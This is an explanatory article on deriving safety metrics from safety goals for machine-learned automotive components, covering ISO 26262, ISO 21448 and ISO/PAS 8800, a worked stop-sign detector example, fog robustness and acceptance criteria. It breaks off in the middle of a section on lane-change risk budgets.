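# Deriving safety metrics from safety goals and tracking them through the development of an AI system

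## Safety goals, requirements and the need for metrics in learned systems

A safety goal is a top-level requirement on a whole system, meant to prevent or mitigate a hazardous event such as a car hitting a pedestrian. A safety metric is a measurable quantity that bears on whether the system, or part of it, meets such a requirement. Engineers have derived hardware failure rates from safety goals for decades in cars, aircraft, railways and chemical plants. Machine learning extends this practice to software, because a model trained on examples makes some mistakes however carefully its developers work, and someone has to decide how many are tolerable and how to count them.

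### From a hazard to requirements on parts

The method is most developed for road vehicles, where it is based on ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety. The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, 2018). *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the process. Engineers identify hazards, which are system states or events that could lead to a crash, and assess the risk of each. They write safety goals to mitigate the hazards, then refine each goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements.

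One hazard of a self-driving car in a town is that it fails to brake for a person in its path. To assess the risk, the team rates the hazard on three scales from the standard, which *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (survival uncertain), exposure from E1 to E4 according to how probable the situation is, and controllability from C0 to C3 according to how hard it is for anyone to avert the harm. This hazard gets the highest rating on all three scales because a pedestrian hit at town speed may well die (S3), a car in town meets pedestrians constantly (E4), and nobody sits at the wheel ready to brake (C3). It therefore falls in the strictest integrity level, which determines how rigorous development must be. The safety goal might then be that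 the car shall brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian in its path.

Engineers cannot design a brake or a camera from the safety goal alone. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, decelerates at 7 metres per second squared and needs one second from detection to full braking. It covers about 14 metres in that second and about 14 more while stopping, or about 28 metres in total. The brakes therefore have a requirement on deceleration, the computer has one on delay, and the detector must report every pedestrian in the car's path before the distance falls to 28 metres.

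The brakes and the computer have ordinary engineering requirements, but the detector has to recognise pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki point out that nobody can write a complete specification for this, since people understand such categories partly through examples. In addition, no trained model will detect every pedestrian.

### Why a pedestrian goes undetected

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes ISO 26262, which defines random hardware errors as ones that "can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follow a probability distribution. For example, radiation can flip a bit in the car's computer, or a camera connector can work loose. Because manufacturers use thousands of identical components, they can count failures per hour and predict the rate for the next batch.

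A systematic fault has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing process or the documentation, and only a change there removes it. For example, two parts of a program might write to the same variable at the same moment and erase the list of detected pedestrians before the braking software reads it. Every car with that version of the program has the fault from the day it leaves the factory.

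A network can run exactly as its developers built it and still miss a person in a wheelchair at dusk because its training images contained few such people. This is a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance or specification that can cause harm without any fault. ISO 26262 does not cover such cases, but a companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers both kinds of insufficiency. A specification might be insufficient, for example, because it did not require the detector to recognise people in wheelchairs.

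An analysis that covers only malfunctions can leave an insufficiency unaddressed. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a driver-assistance feature for hands-off motorway driving. In their example, the car is on a similar road near a motorway, but the software locates it on the motorway. The driver accepts the offer of hands-off driving, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. Under ISO 26262, the team rated the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which is too low for any integrity level, and noted that the driver was responsible anyway. Under ISO 21448, the same severity and controllability ratings required a further assessment of the remaining risk because both were above zero. The team then assumed, for illustration, that this risk was too high. The example is therefore evidence that the two analyses can disagree about a feature, but it tells us little about how dangerous this one is.

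### Rigour of process, and where it runs out

Safety engineers rely on rigorous development to make conventional software safe, rather than setting a failure rate for it. Under what Salay and Czarnecki call the safety assurance principle, adequate rigour reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. ISO 26262 specifies 83 methods for achieving that rigour, by their count, from coding guidelines to kinds of test, and the strength of each recommendation depends on the integrity level. Civil aviation takes the same approach to software. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aircraft engineers allocate probability limits to hardware, such as one in a thousand per flight hour for a failure with minor effects, while the guidelines for software intentionally avoid failure probabilities.

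Code does not wear out. Given the same input and internal state, it returns the same output, so a bug that produces a wrong answer once will do so again whenever those conditions recur. It makes sense to remove a bug once it is known, and engineers cannot count the bugs they have not found.

But most of this rigour consists of checking, which needs a specification and an implementation that a reviewer can read. Salay and Czarnecki worked out how many of the standard's methods still apply when one of these is missing, giving double weight to the highly recommended methods. With readable code but no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still applied. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, nearly all the testing methods still applied, but only about a quarter of the verification methods did. A deep neural network for detecting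 pedestrians lacks both a full specification and readable logic. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but even fewer methods can apply to it.

### A probability for a deterministic model

At first sight a learned model has no more claim to a failure probability than a conventional program. Once training has stopped, Pai notes, the model is deterministic. It gives an identical image an identical answer, right or wrong, every time. The chance comes from outside, from the mix of inputs that the world supplies. Pai defines the model's probability of failure over that mix:

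P(failure) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x, where p(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian whose umbrella hides the head and shoulders, and nobody else. If one in a thousand of the pedestrians the car meets in a dry town are hidden this way, the probability of failure is 0.001. If one in a hundred are in a rainy town, the same detector has a probability of failure of 0.01. The probability therefore depends on the operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) as well as the model, and a measurement from one place may not hold in another. Adding a second copy of the same network does not help the way a second brake circuit would, because both copies fail on the same images.

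All of this also applies to conventional software. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) treats software in general as a fixed mapping from random inputs to outputs, whose failures can look as randomly timed as hardware failures if the distribution of inputs stays the same. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives two reasons for measuring learned components in particular: components built from data are likely to keep some systematic faults, and developers have good techniques for estimating how often those faults will show. Engineers can at least aim for no faults in a hand-written brake controller, but they know beforehand that some will remain in a learned detector. An argument based only on rigorous development would omit these remaining faults, which are the most important thing to account for.

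*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) disputes this step, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. The point about design problems seems right, because engineers can't learn from a failure probability of 0.001 that umbrellas are causing the misses. They still have to look at the individual misses. The claim of infeasibility is harder to accept for a perception model, because developers can run it on many thousands of labelled images and count the errors. It becomes a serious objection when the tolerable failure probability is so small that no affordable test would contain even one failure.

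### The basic metrics

To count errors, testers run the detector on images in which people have marked every pedestrian with a box. They must first decide how closely the detector's box must match the marked box to count as a hit. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. This is a hit if the required overlap is 0.5. If the required overlap is 0.75, the detector's box counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as missed.

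The detector also gives each box a confidence score, and the system ignores any box that scores below a threshold that engineers choose. The table shows invented counts for one detector at three thresholds, using 1,000 marked pedestrians.

| Confidence threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 | 400 | 25 | 60% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 810 | 190 | 90 | 81% | 90% |
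| 0.2 | 950 | 50 | 950 | 95% | 50% |

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, or hits divided by hits plus false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 140 misses but adds 860 false alarms, which are also hazardous if they make the car brake hard.

Average precision summarizes the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. In a simple version, testers multiply each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and add up the results. Here that gives 0.60 × 0.96 + 0.21 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.50, or about 0.84. Real evaluations use many more thresholds, and benchmarks differ in how they draw the curve. Average precision is useful for ranking models, but a car runs at one threshold, so only the row for that threshold describes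 its misses and false alarms.

Recall is the closest of these metrics to the safety goal. The share of pedestrians missed, which is one minus recall, estimates Pai's probability of failure for pedestrians if the test images have the same mix of pedestrians and conditions as the road. If testers collect images only on sunny days, the estimate will be too low.

### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The road-vehicle industry has had a document for this work since December 2024, when ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It supplements two older standards, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies.

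*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) places the trained model under ISO/PAS 8800 and the hand-written code that prepares its inputs under ISO 26262, even where that code is part of the AI system. ISO 21448 also applies when the function depends on complex sensors such as cameras. A pedestrian detector therefore falls under all three documents, while the battery-charge estimator that Skoglund and colleagues studied falls under only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

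Hazard analysis is outside the specification's scope, so the lifecycle it defines starts when the vehicle's safety engineers hand over requirements for the AI system. The developers begin an assurance argument, the structured reasoning that links evidence to the claim that the system is acceptably safe. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) describes building this argument as an activity that spans the entire lifecycle.

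The developers next derive the AI safety requirements. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI, lists what the specification requires. The developers must trace each refined requirement either to something they received from outside, such as the 28 metres, or to a possible cause of insufficiency, such as umbrellas. If the model meets a requirement only for some of its inputs, they must report that to the team responsible for the surrounding system.

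In the design phase, the developers justify their choice of AI technology and add measures against the errors they expect, perhaps a radar that does not depend on seeing a face. Data has its own lifecycle within the larger one, covering requirements, design, collection, checking and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues stress the two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the dataset requirements that serve it. For example, a safety requirement about umbrellas leads to a dataset requirement for images of people under umbrellas. Verification then tests the AI system against its own requirements, and validation tests whether meeting them achieves the intended safety once the system is in the vehicle. Alongside these tests, a safety analysis traces errors to their causes. After release, the developers monitor the system in use with metrics that can show when a claim in the argument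 is no longer true, and they must have any modified AI system approved again before it returns to the road.

The phases form a loop. Skoglund and colleagues observe that if suitable data is too hard to find, or the model does not generalise to new conditions, the requirements have to go back to the vehicle level. Engineers there can restrict the operating conditions, for example by keeping the car off the road in heavy rain, or add a different kind of sensor.

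ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply numerical targets. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product, and instead offers principles that each project can use to build its own argument. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that the tolerable risk for the whole vehicle has already been broken down into error rates for the AI component, using the two older standards. It argues that those standards do not provide such a breakdown for cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. If this is right, the hardest step in deriving the metrics comes before the lifecycle begins.

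ISO/PAS 8800 is still in its first edition, and ISO lists it for revision into an International Standard. ISO recorded a proposal for a second part of the specification as abandoned on 16 March 2026. The successor is a new series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Both entered the committee's work programme on 7 October 2026, an early stage before any committee draft. Part 2 is intended to apply to every kind of AI, with later parts for particular methods such as machine learning. Since 2 June 2026, ISO's working group on safety and artificial intelligence has also been preparing TR 25016, a technical report on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases.

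## System, model and data requirements in one example: a stop-sign detector

Hawkins's guide for BSI applies the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle to one component, a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car in the UK. A camera streams images, and ordinary code evens out the lighting and rejects unusable frames. The model then draws a box round each sign and labels it. A database tracks the labelled objects, and a decision component uses the database to decide when to brake. Hawkins sets requirements at three levels: what the car needs from the detector, what score the model must reach, and what the images must contain.

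Hawkins's guide is an illustration that makes a single pass through the lifecycle, where a real project would make many, and leaves out parts of the specification. It does not work through the clauses on safety analysis, measures during operation or confidence in software tools, all of which appear in ISO's published contents list. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example, words one requirement more clearly, and adds the step of installing the model on the car's computer. The example includes enough numbers to check whether each requirement follows from the one above it, but they are not evidence about a real detector.

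### What the car needs from the detector

The derivation should start from the number of stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles. Paterson and colleagues suggest setting this by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing it by the number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles gives the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so engineers then work out how many of those frames need a detection for the car to respond in time. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

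- The detector must find stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a stop sign where there is none.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Neither document gives the permitted number of misses, the expected number of signs or the rule by which the decision component acts, so nobody can check whether 95% is the right figure. Suppose a detector finds 95 of 100 signs in every frame but never finds the other five, perhaps because they are faded. It meets the requirement, yet the car drives through five stop signs. Another detector might also miss 5% of frames, but with the misses spread evenly over all 100 signs, and the car could stop at every one. The requirement would have to cover a sequence of frames to distinguish these two detectors.

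The 80 metres depends on the car's top speed and braking, which are also missing. With a one-second delay and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 80 metres from about 69 km/h. From 60 miles per hour (97 km/h), the limit on many UK country roads, it needs about 147 metres.

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) does state its assumptions for a similar distance. Its car travels at 60 km/h, slows by about 20 km/h per second, and is said to need around 50 metres to stop. Braking at that rate would take three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, which is only 25 metres. The car would cover 50 metres in three seconds if it did not slow down, so the paper's figure contains either a mistake or an unstated margin. The larger figure is the safer one here, and readers can find the discrepancy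 only because the paper states its assumptions.

The limit on false detections is ambiguous. In Hawkins's wording, where there is no stop sign the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This could mean that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of such frames, or that it may report a sign that isn't there as long as its confidence is no higher than 99%. Paterson and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the probability of a false detection to be under 1% in each frame.

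At an assumed 30 frames a second, the detector processes 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1% false-detection rate means 1,080 false detections an hour, or about one every three seconds. The car cannot brake for each of these, so the decision component has to filter them. It could ignore any detection that lasts for a single frame, but an advertising board that the model misreads in every frame would still pass this filter. Hawkins also mentions using the car's GPS location to judge how likely a stop sign is. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the filter, which neither document specifies.

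### One score for three requirements

Hawkins replaces all three requirements with one for the model, which must detect stop signs with a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Under a further requirement, the model must achieve this score across listed ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

*EPSM* (2025), a paper on safety metrics for driving perception, defines mean average precision as the mean of the average precision over all types of object. If the mean covers all 43 types of sign in Hawkins's dataset, a model that scores 0.92 on 42 types and 0.10 on stop signs would pass. The phrase "in detecting a stop sign" suggests that the score is for stop signs alone, which avoids the problem.

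The requirement also omits how much a predicted box must overlap the true one to count as a hit. *ROD-Dataset* (Zandi, Azami and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on street obstacles photographed from a pedestrian's height. Traffic signs scored 0.884 when the required overlap was 0.5, and 0.662 when the score was averaged over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. An overlap of 0.5 is usual, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, uses 0.7 because a safety-critical task needs more accurate boxes.

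Even if the team settles both points, an average precision of 0.90 does not imply that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 signs with no false alarms and misses the other ten at every confidence threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the precision-recall curve ends, so the area under the curve, which is the average precision, is exactly 0.90. This detector meets the model requirement but cannot, at any threshold, meet the 95% requirement it was derived from.

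Precision never exceeds 1, so average precision never exceeds the highest recall the detector can reach. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that recall is at least 90% at some threshold. Raising the target to 0.95 would guarantee at least 95% recall at some threshold, but that threshold might produce too many false alarms to be usable.

The link to false detections fails because precision is a share of detections, whereas the car's requirement is a share of frames, and the relation between them depends on how common stop signs are. Suppose a detector finds 95% of signs and makes a false detection in 1% of the frames without one. If half the test images contain a stop sign, its precision is 99%. If the car passes ten stop signs in an hour, each in view for six seconds, the detector makes 1,710 correct detections and 1,062 false ones, for a precision of 62%. The detector's error rates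 are the same in both cases, but its average precision would be much lower on the road.

For the 1.2-metre limit, Hawkins recognises that overlap between boxes in an image does not measure distance on the road. In the guide, Hawkins asks developers to show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the limit. Safety requires the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out has a box with too little overlap. Neither is generally true. If the detector's box for a 75-centimetre-wide sign is one sign-width too far to the side, the overlap is zero, but the estimated position is only 75 centimetres out. If the box is centred correctly but 10% too large in both dimensions, the overlap is 0.83, which would pass most rules. A car that judges distance from the sign's apparent size would then place a sign 80 metres away at about 73 metres, an error of seven metres.

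### What the composite score gains and hides

Average precision is a good score for ranking candidate models because it combines precision and recall. Recall alone would mislead developers, because a model that predicts stop signs everywhere has perfect recall. Average precision penalises such a model. It also doesn't depend on a confidence threshold, so developers can compare models before choosing a threshold. Researchers routinely publish it, which helps a team judge whether a target of 0.90 is ambitious.

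Hawkins describes the score as a weighted assessment of the three requirements, but the weights come from the geometry of the curve and were not chosen by considering harm. A detector that finds 98% of signs at a steady precision of 92% scores about 0.90, the same as one that finds 90% with no false alarms, even though the first would sometimes make the car brake for signs that don't exist and the second would miss more real signs.

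Ranking by the composite score can also favour the wrong model. Zandi and colleagues compared six small detectors from the YOLO family, which Hawkins also uses. YOLOv9t had the highest mean average precision, but YOLO12n had the highest recall, at 88.9% against 88.0%. With one training run per model, a gap that small could be chance. The difference was larger for traffic signs. Of the 104 in the test images, YOLOv9t found about 90, while YOLOv8n, which ranked fourth on mean average precision, found about 97. Zandi and colleagues conclude that recall should decide which model to use, but their detector warns pedestrians, who can ignore a needless vibration. A car that stops for a sign that isn't there may be hit from behind, so its engineers have to limit both missed signs and false detections.

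Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold on one metric is rarely enough for safety, although their example uses one. To choose between candidate models, they plot missed signs against false detections and pick a Pareto-optimal model, meaning no other candidate does better on one without doing worse on the other. Hawkins plots mean average precision at this step, which gives only one number per model and so cannot show that trade-off.

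To decide whether to accept a model, rather than just rank it against others, a team needs separate limits on misses, false detections and position errors, all measured at the confidence threshold the car will use. Gauerhof and colleagues set separate limits on two of these for their pedestrian detector, which may miss a person in no more than one frame in five and must locate each person to within 50 centimetres.

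### Five data requirements and 52,000 German images

Hawkins derives five data requirements from the two model requirements and applies them to about 52,000 images from German roads.

| Data requirement | Check that Hawkins describes |
|---|---|
| Images represent what the car's own camera will see | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removed images of irrelevant German signs |
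| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | The team trained the labellers and inspected a random sample of boxes |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
| Samples cover each viable combination of the listed conditions | The team found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

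Several of these checks do not show that the requirement is met. Removing German signs eliminates irrelevant signs but does not add the UK signs that Germany lacks. UK regulations define hundreds of signs, so a dataset with 43 classes cannot contain an equal number of each. These gaps matter little for stop signs, which look much the same in both countries. However, UK traffic keeps to the left, so most signs appear on the other side of the image, and the camera check would not reveal this difference.

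The requirement on boxes sets no upper limit on their size, so a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Gauerhof and colleagues therefore also forbid boxes more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Even 10% is a loose limit if the car has to estimate distance from the size of the box.

The requirement on combinations covers up to 1,728 of them, because rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage have three each. With 43 classes, that makes 74,304 cases, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are not viable, such as strong glare in thick fog, but the team would have to list the viable ones before anyone could check coverage.

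Hawkins does not name the dataset. Its size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, for which *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) gives 51,840 images in 43 classes. The benchmark's training images come in groups of 30 of the same physical sign, and each sign nearly fills its image. A model can learn to classify signs from such images, but not to locate them in a street scene. The images also include no roads without signs on which to count false detections. If this is the dataset, it cannot support the requirements for a detector, however well the team balances the classes.

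### How much fog a haze level of 0.5 represents

People outside the development team assembled separate images for verification, with extra examples of extreme conditions and difficult combinations. Hawkins concentrates on fog, which is particularly hard for this car's camera, and finds that mean average precision stays at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. The guide gives no such result for rain, glare, light, obscuration or damage. The detector is also supposed to detect signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but Hawkins gives no measurement of how well human drivers do.

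The haze scale comes from a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed for image classifiers, which name the object in an image without locating it. Testers blend every pixel with a uniform fog colour:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × original pixel + ε × fog colour

A haze level ε of 0 leaves the image unchanged, and a level of 1 makes it a solid block of colour. The 2021 experiments used 32-by-32-pixel crops of seven German speed-limit signs, and one of the models was called 3B, the same name as Hawkins's selected model, 3b. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues describe their version of the fog plot as an illustrative example and note that checking the accuracy of the boxes takes a separate method. The plot is therefore weak evidence about any detector.

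Even if the result is taken at face value, 0.5 has no physical unit, and the model requirement lists fog only as none, low, medium or high. Optics can relate the haze level to visibility. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which the share of an object's light that reaches the camera through uniform fog is e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β the density of the fog. Light scattered by the fog makes up the rest, so the haze level on a sign is 1 − e^(−βd). Visibility is the distance at which only 5% of the light gets through, which is about 3/β. The table applies these formulas to a stop sign.

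| Visibility | Haze level on a sign 80 metres away | Distance at which haze reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 231 m |
| 346 m | 0.50 | 80 m |
| 165 m | 0.77 | 38 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 12 m |

Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres. The last three rows are the light, moderate and dense fog in *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset. A haze level of 0.5 therefore covers the full 80 metres only in fog thinner than *FogDrive*'s light fog. In light fog, the verified range ends at 38 metres, but a car at 50 km/h needs about 46 metres to stop gently after a one-second delay.

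Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say that the result supports the robustness requirement only if the haze expected in normal operation is below 0.5. By these figures, the car would have to slow down or hand over control when visibility falls below about 350 metres. Hawkins allows for this, noting that verification may lead the team to restrict the car to driving in fog up to a certain level.

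## Setting a measurable target for a safety goal

Hawkins's guide does not give a figure for how often the car may run a stop sign. That figure should follow from an acceptance criterion, which is the maximum level of harm allowed for the whole system, usually given as a rate per hour or per use.

In the European Union, the manufacturer of an automated driving system "shall define the acceptance criteria" under Regulation 2022/1426, as quoted in *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024). A footnote in the regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or 100 per billion hours, but manufacturers may argue for another.

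Carmakers did not need an explicit criterion for acceptable risk in driver assistance because, as Salem and colleagues explain, a driver who can overrule the system serves as the reference. There is no such reference when the car drives itself while its occupant reads.

### Three ways to choose an acceptance criterion

Positive risk balance means that using the system must, on average, reduce risk compared with human driving. BMW applied this criterion to its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road but stays available to take over. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method and writes the criterion as an inequality:

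k × injury rate of the system < injury rate of human drivers

The factor k is a safety margin greater than 1. The inequality must hold separately for all injuries, for severe injuries or worse, and for deaths. The framework gives an example with illustrative accident statistics of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of human driving. The human fatality rate is therefore 10⁻⁸ per hour. If k is 2, the system must cause fewer than five deaths per billion hours.

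This criterion uses a risk that people already live with and that accident records measure. But the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system could beat it and still drive worse than an attentive person. The "careful and competent" driver that Paterson and colleagues suggest is a stricter comparison, although accident statistics do not list such drivers separately. The measured rate is also uncertain, because ten deaths are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 5 to 18 per billion hours. A k of 2 would barely cover that uncertainty. An average can also improve while some people become less safe, for example if fewer drivers die but more people are hit beside broken-down cars.

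The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. The figure for human drivers has to leave out the same kind of collision, or the comparison will favor the system.

"At least as good as the existing system" is a rule from French railways, abbreviated GAMAB in French. For cars, it is nearly the same as positive risk balance, because the existing system is a human driver. In aviation, the comparison is with older equipment. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, applies such a rule in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, accepting the risk from introducing AI only if it is no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system. The rule suits industries with long safety records and prevents new technology from lowering the level of safety already achieved.

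Setting a target from historical failure rates requires a comparable earlier system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2024) points out that railways often set targets this way, but that the rates are less relevant for trains that rely on machine learning. Engineers can still use an old rate to set a maximum for total deaths, but it gives them little idea of where a learned obstacle detector will fail, because the older technology failed in other ways.

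"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle from British safety law, requires the developer to keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. Suppose a fleet will drive for 300 million hours with the system switched on, causing 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and a better radar would halve that rate for £5 million. The radar would prevent 1.5 deaths at about £3.3 million each, which is within the range that governments spend on road safety, so the manufacturer could hardly justify leaving it out. If the rate were already 10⁻⁹, the same radar would cost £33 million per death prevented, and the manufacturer could reasonably leave it out.

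ALARP's strength is that it still requires improvements after the system becomes safer than human drivers. It is harder to derive metrics from because the acceptable risk depends on which safety measures exist and what they cost, so there is no number to aim for at the start of a project. Alone, it would also permit a large risk that is expensive to fix, which is why British regulators combine it with an upper limit on risk that no saving can justify exceeding.

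Abbaspour and colleagues list these three principles and a fourth, minimum endogenous mortality, which allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to the natural death rate of the healthiest age group. They write that the principles ensure a risk no greater than that of a competent human driver or the incumbent system, but this is true only of the two comparative rules. ALARP involves no comparison with a driver, and the mortality rule compares the risk with a natural death rate instead. For a self-driving car, positive risk balance is the most useful starting point because it gives engineers a number to divide. They can then use ALARP to reduce the risk further.

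### Acceptance criteria and validation targets

ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, separates the acceptance criterion from the validation target. The acceptance criterion is how much harm is tolerable, and the validation target is the test result required as evidence that the system meets it. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how teams break a global criterion down into targets for classes of scenario. Each target can be measured in simulation, on a test track or on the road, with a stated statistical confidence.

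BMW's framework gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that can steer only gently, so that a driver can easily correct it. From an acceptance criterion, the team might conclude that it can tolerate one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours. The validation target for showing this with 95% confidence would be about 3,000 hours of test driving without a failure, because an assistant that failed once per 1,000 hours would have only a 5% chance of lasting that long. If the team wants 99% confidence, the target rises to about 4,600 hours, while the tolerable harm stays the same.

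For a rate of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, the same arithmetic gives 300 million hours of driving without a death, which no manufacturer can complete before release. The team therefore has to break the criterion into smaller parts and work with those.

### A budget for one scenario

BMW's framework divides the tolerable risk among hazard scenarios, each with its own budget. In one of them, a vehicle has come to a stop between two lanes of a traffic jam. The car ahead steers round it, and the automated car will hit it unless it reacts. The risk from such a short-lived scenario is a product of four factors:

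deaths per hour = encounters per hour × P(system fails) × P(collision if it fails) × P(death if they collide)

In fleet data, the scenario occurs once every 50 hours, or 0.02 times per hour. A failure to react always leads to a collision, because the stopped vehicle will not move out of the way. Statistics on similar crashes suggest that one collision in ten is fatal. If the system never reacted, it would cause 0.02 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.002 deaths per hour, or one every 500 hours. That is 200,000 times the human rate in the example.

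The example allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Solving for the probability of failure gives:

P(system fails) = 10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The system may therefore fail in at most one encounter in two million. This is the first number in the derivation that engineers can give to the people who build the sensors and train the models.

The budget is a tenth of the human fatality rate, a share the framework assumes without deriving. Ten scenarios with equal budgets would use up the entire human rate, and with a k of 2, five would reach the acceptance criterion. The team therefore has to track the budgets and keep their sum within that criterion. The framework treats each budget as provisional, and the team can shift shares between scenarios once it knows how well the system handles them. Each shift changes a performance target. For example, doubling this scenario's budget would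 relax its limit to one failure in a million encounters, and the budgets of other scenarios would have to shrink by the same total amount.

The team repeats the calculation for less serious injuries, but in this example the limit on deaths is the strictest. Human drivers cause 150 injuries per billion hours that are severe or worse, so the limit, a tenth of that, is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Even if every collision caused such an injury, the system could fail in 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters, which is more than the limit on deaths allows.

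The multiplication can understate the risk if the same condition makes failures more likely and collisions more deadly. Suppose half the encounters happen at night. The system fails in one in a million encounters at night and never by day, and a collision is fatal 15% of the time at night and 5% by day. The average probability of failure per encounter is still 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the average probability that a collision is fatal is still 0.1, so the formula gives 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The true rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 50% higher. For such cases, the framework recommends using cautious estimates or splitting the scenario, here into day and night.

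The frequency of the scenario also depends on its definition. The team must specify the speeds it covers and how far the stopped vehicle protrudes into the lane, since a looser definition would include more encounters, some of them harmless. If cars encountered the scenario once every 25 hours, the tolerable probability of failure would halve.

Nobody can test a limit of one in two million directly, because at one encounter per 50 hours, two million encounters would take 100 million hours of driving. BMW instead splits the task among three kinds of sensor that vote on emergency braking, and estimates the remaining risk by simulation.

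### Accepting the risk or changing the product

Not every scenario needs a safety requirement. For example, a tree might fall onto the motorway between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. The framework's example assumes that records show one falling tree on German motorways in ten years, and the team doubles this rate to be cautious. After allowing for the number of lanes and the gap between cars, the scenario occurs about 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The team assumes that the system never reacts, that a collision always follows and that one in ten collisions causes a severe injury. The result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate for injuries that are severe or worse. The team accepts this risk and writes no requirement.

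An accepted risk still counts towards the total, because 250 such scenarios would add up to the human rate. The framework allows teams to accept a risk only in short-lived scenarios. If the system must handle a situation continuously, such as following a lorry, the team always has to write a requirement.

When the tolerable failure rate is unrealistically low, the team can change the product. The framework's example is automatic lane changing. The danger here lasts for as long as a wrong lane change could cause a crash, so the formula uses the share of driving time in that situation and a failure rate per hour:

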